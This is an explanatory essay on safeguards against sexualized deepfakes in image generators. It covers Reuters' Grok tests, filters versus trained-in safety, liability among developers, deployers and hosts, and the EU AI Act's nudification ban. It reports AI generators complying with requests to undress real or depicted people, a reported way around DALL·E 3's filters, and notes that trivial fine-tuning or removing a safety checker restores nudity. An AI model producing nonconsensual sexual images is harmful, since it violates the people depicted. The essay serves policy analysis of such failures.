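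Reuters ran the most informative test. Nine reporters gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

| Dates | Prompts | Sexualized pictures |
|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 (67%) |

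In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. Reuters couldn't tell whether the lower rate in the second test came from a change to the system or from chance, and either is plausible with samples this small. The reporters hadn't requested full nudity, and the pictures didn't include it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused identical or nearly identical prompts, so a company could clearly have had better rules.

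These results show a general weakness of rules enforced outside the model. A company may offer the same generator through a public account, a private chat, an app and a website, and it has to apply each new rule in every one. A limit trained into the weights would apply in all of them. But xAI didn't disclose what its measures were, and they may have included some retraining, so the results don't show how well filters alone would have worked.

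The January rules were also narrow. WIRED had reviewed 500 Grok pictures from that month and found that in about 5% of them, users had made Grok remove religious or cultural clothing from women or add it. SmarterArticles points out that X's announcement dealt with bikinis and revealing clothing but didn't mention uncovering a woman's hair. One woman has since sued over pictures that she alleges Grok made of her without her hijab, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

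Researchers told WIRED that filters added to Grok since January seemed to have reduced "undress" pictures of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom, the British media regulator, found that some users who hadn't verified their age could still see pornography on X. The company changed its systems to block such material consistently only after that finding. Rules introduced quickly seem to need outside checks like this, because the company that announces them has good reason to declare the problem solved.

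### Faster changes to the weights

Supporters of trained-in safety can reply that changing the weights no longer has to be slow. UCE, for example, takes less than a minute. AlignGuard has an add-on, often called an adapter, for each category of harm. A hosted service could keep these adapters separate from the generator and load a different set for each group of users. Teenagers might get the adapters that suppress nudity and gore, while a medical publisher would get neither.

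Putting trained-in safety in an adapter that loads separately would give it much of a filter's flexibility, but only by making it removable. By the test of separability, such an adapter counts as a filter. The risk of removal is small on a hosted service, but anyone who downloaded the generator could leave the adapter out.

After making the edit, a developer also has to test far more than the new rule, because erasure can damage unrelated pictures, such as those of food. A bad filter rule can do a lot of damage too, but users will notice that the service is refusing their requests, and the operator can switch the rule off. A hosted service can restore its old weights almost as quickly, if somebody notices the problem.

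Several methods also did worse when handling many concepts at once. A policy with many rules that change every few months is therefore hard to maintain by editing the model's weights, even if each edit is fast.

### Easy to tighten, easy to loosen

A company that can add a rule in an afternoon can also remove one that quickly, perhaps because users complain or a competitor is more permissive. Jang expected people to see the 2025 changes as lower safety standards, and she disagreed with that interpretation. In her view, the purpose of releasing a product gradually is to change policies in response to experience. That is a reasonable defense of OpenAI's decision on public figures, since a total ban also blocked satire and history lessons. It is less reassuring as a general principle, because the company that changes the policy also decides what it has learned.

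A developer can reverse a limit built into the weights by training the model further, but training and testing a new version takes longer and involves more people than changing an external filter. This delay is an advantage for a ban on sexual images of children, which no legitimate user wants relaxed, but with a disputed rule about politicians it could leave a bad decision in place for months.

Outsiders may not notice when a service loosens a filter unless they repeat the same test. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran their spring tests of election disinformation on six image generators before the November 2026 midterms and found that only one company had made real safety improvements. NewsGuard found in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant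 des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Companies that host their own generators could have tightened their filters within days, so they probably weren't held back by the difficulty of changing the rules.

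## Who is responsible when safeguards fail

A company that trains, hosts and filters its own generator has nobody else to blame when a harmful picture gets past its safeguards. But often one company trains the generator and publishes the weights, another builds an app around it, a third hosts the app, and a user uploads a photograph and types the request. Each can blame the others, because any of them could have prevented the picture.

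The technical split between trained-in safety and filters therefore becomes a split of duties.

| Party | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Filter training data, fine-tune the generator, test it before release | Can't see how people use downloaded copies |
| Deployer | Choose a generator, check prompts and pictures, suspend accounts | Had no say in how the developer trained the generator |
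| Hosting platform | Test apps and models, set conditions for listing them, remove them | Has no control over copies on private computers |
| User | Decide what to request and what to share | May not know which safeguards are missing |

Deployers can argue that the developer should bear most of the responsibility. The developer chose the training images, and a small company that downloads the finished model can't inspect them. If the developer leaves a dangerous ability in the model, every deployer who builds an app on it has to solve the problem separately.

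Developers can reply that they have no contact with the people who use the model. The same generator may serve a medical publisher and a drawing app for children, which need different rules. The deployer knows which kind of product it is running. It also has the user's earlier requests and can add a filter without training anything.

Both arguments are sound, so the developer and the deployer may each rely on the other. Suppose the developer's training would stop 80% of requests for fake nudes, the deployer's filters would stop 90%, and their failures are independent. With both safeguards, 2% of requests succeed. That rises to 10% if the developer leaves the problem to the filters, 20% if the deployer leaves it to the training, and 100% if each leaves it to the other.

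### Filters as a license condition

Contracts are one way to stop that from happening. Black Forest Labs lets people download FLUX.2 klein 9B, one of its open models, for non-commercial use. Its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires users either to "implement and maintain content filtering measures" against unlawful or infringing content, using the company's filters or their own, or to make sure that the pictures are reviewed for such content before anyone distributes or displays them.

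The review option makes this term much weaker than a requirement to run filters. The license doesn't specify who must review the images or how thoroughly, so a hobbyist who glances at each picture before posting it has arguably complied. The filter option has no standard of accuracy either, and a short list of forbidden words might satisfy it. Someone who never shows the pictures to anybody may have nothing to review, though the license separately forbids users to generate sexual images of children or nonconsensual intimate images, even in private.

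These terms also don't cover most public apps, because the non-commercial license excludes any use involving direct interaction with end users. A company that wants to use klein 9B on a public website needs a separate commercial license. The filter condition therefore applies mainly to researchers, hobbyists and companies trying out the model, and Black Forest Labs can't see what they generate.

Checking compliance would be difficult. The license doesn't require users to keep records, report to the company or accept an audit. Black Forest Labs could send test requests to any public app that uses the model, read the app's code if its author has published it, and test modified versions that people upload. None of these checks would cover images generated on a private computer. A stricter license could require users to keep logs, but a dishonest user could falsify them, and honest users might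 reasonably object to recording everything they generate.

A breach ends the license automatically, whether or not the company finds out. Users also agree to cover the company's losses from claims connected with missing filters, but the company can recover only what they can pay. A woman who appears in a fake nude would have to rely on the general law, because the license gives no rights to third parties.

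The license is unclear about accidental damage to trained-in safety. It allows fine-tuning but forbids using any means to "enable functionality disabled by" the model. Training on four photographs of a dog restored the ability to generate nudity in some edited versions of Stable Diffusion. If ordinary customization did the same in klein 9B, the user might breach the license without knowing it.

NVIDIA's model card for a smaller FLUX.2 model, *flux.2-klein-4b*, recommends safeguards but does not require them. It says users "should implement robust safety guardrails," such as content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls, and should update them as risks change. It also says users are responsible for the model's inputs and outputs. It refers them to Black Forest Labs for details of the safety work done in training, and to NVIDIA's own Cosmos guardrails for filters.

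NVIDIA didn't develop the model and can't watch what a business does with a downloaded copy, so it is reasonable to expect the business to add filters. But the model card has little information to help the business choose them. NVIDIA marks the size, source and properties of the training, testing and evaluation data as "Undisclosed." The business also needs to know which harmful pictures the generator still makes and how often, and the card has no such figures. NVIDIA also offers a hosted trial of the model, where it could run the filters itself.

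### Undressing apps on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts 1.5 million "Spaces," small web apps that let anyone run a model in a browser. Its rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), written for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined both the filters in popular Spaces and the models behind them.

Researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the finished pictures, usually with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. The true shares may be somewhat higher, since a Space could send requests to an outside service that runs its own checks.

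Missing filters would matter less if the models refused to make the pictures. To test whether they would, the researchers gave nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request for a topless version. Seven complied. The test was tiny, but the request was undisguised and should have been easy to refuse. The results don't show why the other two models didn't comply.

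The third test measured demand. For a week, the researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. That is doubtful, because people who get an error message may try again in different words, and those looking for fake nudes may be more persistent than those who want to remove a background. But even a much lower share would have made this use easy to foresee.

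Hugging Face's response put most of the duty on the people who build the Spaces. Senator Maggie Hassan summarized the response in a letter to the company, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. According to press reports she cites, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools used safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning pictures across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. Hassan asked what the company had tried and what role the host, the Space's operator and the model's developer each had in preventing misuse.

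The company's position has some merit, because the people who write Spaces use many different models and kinds of code, and one filter may not work with all of them. But Hugging Face also runs Spaces on its own infrastructure, which gives it more control than a site that only stores files. In an August update to its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make pictures that undress people. Hugging Face could run a similar test on popular apps even if filtering all their traffic is impractical.

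Hugging Face's executives took an even broader view of responsibility in an earlier controversy over models hosted on the site. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quotes them as writing that, for deepfake pornography, "responsibility lies with society as a whole." That may be true, but it doesn't help decide who should add an output filter to a particular app.

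### A Microsoft product with an OpenAI generator

Responsibility can be hard to assign when two large companies build a product together. Microsoft's Copilot Designer used OpenAI's DALL·E 3 to make pictures. In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, reported that he had found a way around DALL·E 3's safeguards. Microsoft directed him to OpenAI because the report concerned OpenAI's model. Jones then published an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw DALL·E 3, and took the letter down after Microsoft's legal department told him to.

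Both companies responded publicly in January 2024. OpenAI said Jones's technique didn't get past its safety systems. It described its part as filtering the most explicit material out of the training data and adding further safeguards to its own products, ChatGPT and the DALL·E programming interface. Microsoft said it had passed the report to OpenAI, and that its own teams had confirmed the technique didn't bypass the filters in its image tools.

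These answers fit the technical split but were incomplete. In March, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. By then he was also complaining that Designer produced violent and sexualized pictures from fairly ordinary prompts. Showing that one technique fails to bypass a filter doesn't answer that complaint, because the filter may allow too much.

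Microsoft could tighten its filters without OpenAI's help, and it blocked several of the prompts after the March letter became public. Only OpenAI could change what DALL·E 3 had learned, and it had chosen to filter the model's training data less strictly, which left more for other companies' filters to catch. But Microsoft chose to offer the generator to the public, so it couldn't reasonably leave the whole problem to OpenAI.

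### What the EU ban covers

Since December 2, 2026, two prohibitions in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, have applied regardless of what the companies agree between themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added them. One covers systems that make realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that make sexual images of children.

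The AI Act defines "deployer" differently from most engineers. A company that builds a photo app on someone else's generator and offers it under its own name would normally count as the "provider" of an AI system. The Act's "deployer" is whoever uses the finished system professionally, such as an advertising agency that edits portraits with the app.

A provider breaks the rules in either of two situations:

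banned = intended for such pictures, OR (such pictures are foreseeable AND safeguards are inadequate)

The first condition covers apps that their makers sell for undressing people. The second covers general-purpose systems if the forbidden result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification." The system must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that result and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. For a deployer, as the Act defines the term, only purpose matters, so the advertising agency breaks the rule if it uses the app to make a fake nude, but not if the app produces one by accident.

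The regulation doesn't specify whether safeguards must be trained into the model or added outside it. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law and guide its interpretation, give data cleaning and refusal training as examples, along with prompt guardrails, filters and abuse detection. A provider can choose among these, provided that its safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably work.

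It is less clear how well the safeguards have to work. The binding text requires them to prevent the pictures "reliably," while the recitals accept measures that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Neither gives a number, so a regulator could judge safeguards with the leak rates in OpenAI's Images 2.5 tests, roughly 0.5% and 1% for sexual content, to be either reliable or unreliable. The duty to correct reported misuse gives hosted services a reason to keep at least some safeguards outside the model's weights, where the safeguards can be changed quickly.

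The ban is narrower than its nickname suggests. It leaves out cartoonish pictures and realistic pictures of partly dressed adults whose intimate parts don't show. It therefore usually wouldn't cover a fake picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini, or one that only removes her hijab. The drawing for the nursing textbook would also fall outside the ban because it doesn't depict an identifiable person, though a provider worried about a large fine might still block it.

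### Applying the ban to three kinds of release

A service like ChatGPT is the simplest case because OpenAI trains the generator and runs everything around it. A regulator can therefore judge the system as a whole without deciding which safeguard should have caught a particular picture. OpenAI can combine training and filters as it likes. According to the recitals, providers that keep control of a system, for example through a web interface, could also be expected to follow up on reports of misuse.

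Suppose a small company builds a portrait editor on open weights. It has no interest in fake nudes, but its app makes them on request, as seven of the nine models did for AI Forensics. That result is easy to foresee and reproduce. The company can't defend itself by pointing out that the weights came without filters, because it is the provider of the app. It doesn't have to retrain the generator, though. A good output filter and a way to deal with complaints might be enough.

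The outcome changes if the company designs the same app to make nude pictures of real people. A filter against accidental nudity would then be irrelevant. Under the recitals, the provider should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, which is one of the few safeguards that can't be built into a generator.

Free apps on a platform like Hugging Face are harder to classify. The AI Act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. That can include free products, but the maker of a hobby project might argue that the definition doesn't cover it. The ban also doesn't impose a duty on a platform simply for hosting somebody else's app.

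The most uncertain case is a developer releasing only a model's weights. The prohibitions apply to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. The developer could therefore argue that it hasn't released a system. But the recitals mention open-source releases when they discuss how much correction a provider can reasonably be expected to do, and the Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices. Developers also often publish weights together with code for running the model, which makes the release look more like a system.

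If the ban applies, the developer's responsibility depends largely on what counts as a significant technical modification. Leaving out Stable Diffusion's safety checker was trivial, so a regulator would probably give a developer little credit for a filter that users can remove as easily. The developer would then need trained-in safety, even though the regulation doesn't explicitly require it. Training the model on explicit pictures looks more like a significant modification, and the developer might not be responsible for what happens afterward. Loading an add-on that somebody else has trained falls in between, since it takes very little skill but changes the model.

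Campaigners disagree about who should be liable. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, argued before the law passed that open-source providers shouldn't be liable for misuse by others if they take appropriate precautions and don't explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. It also asked for a clear allocation of liability. The final text partly meets the first request, since it requires only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, but it's unclear how the law applies to model weights released on their own. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on the new prohibitions and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

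### Enforcing the rules

The ban may not cover the person who types the request, because the AI Act exempts people from the duties of deployers when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes (Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, 2026). A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph probably doesn't break the AI Act, but other laws may apply. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that a 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to produce such sexual images and then make them public.

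The maximum fine for companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the lower of the two applies, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000. A fine that size might not deter a profitable business, although an order to leave the market could.

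Different authorities will handle the three kinds of release. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission is also responsible for systems built into very large online platforms. National authorities will generally supervise companies that build apps on someone else's model weights, so oversight of the smallest and most mobile businesses could be split among 27 countries.

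Grok is both made by xAI and built into X, so the Commission would probably oversee it. The January 2026 pictures predate the ban, and many showed people in bikinis or underwear, which the ban mostly doesn't cover when the people are adults. The Commission instead opened an investigation of X that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that this law can cover an AI tool inside a large platform but not a stand-alone nudification app. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law, and neither does filing a lawsuit, such as the one over Grok's alleged pictures of a woman without her hijab.

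The ban on nudification systems fills part of that gap, at least in law. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day or so after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the ban, but it may be hard to enforce against companies outside the EU even years from now. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta whether their app stores, search engine and social networks offer or spread such apps, and what they have done to stop it.

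Some researchers want to turn requests of this kind into legal duties. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated pictures of themselves online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages with a link to a nudification tool next to their biography or portrait.

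Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover such pages as well as the misuse of open-weight models. They also propose requiring hosts, app stores, payment companies and domain registrars to take reasonable care not to support this business. A nudification app would struggle to find customers or collect their money without these companies, even though none of them trains a generator or filters its pictures.
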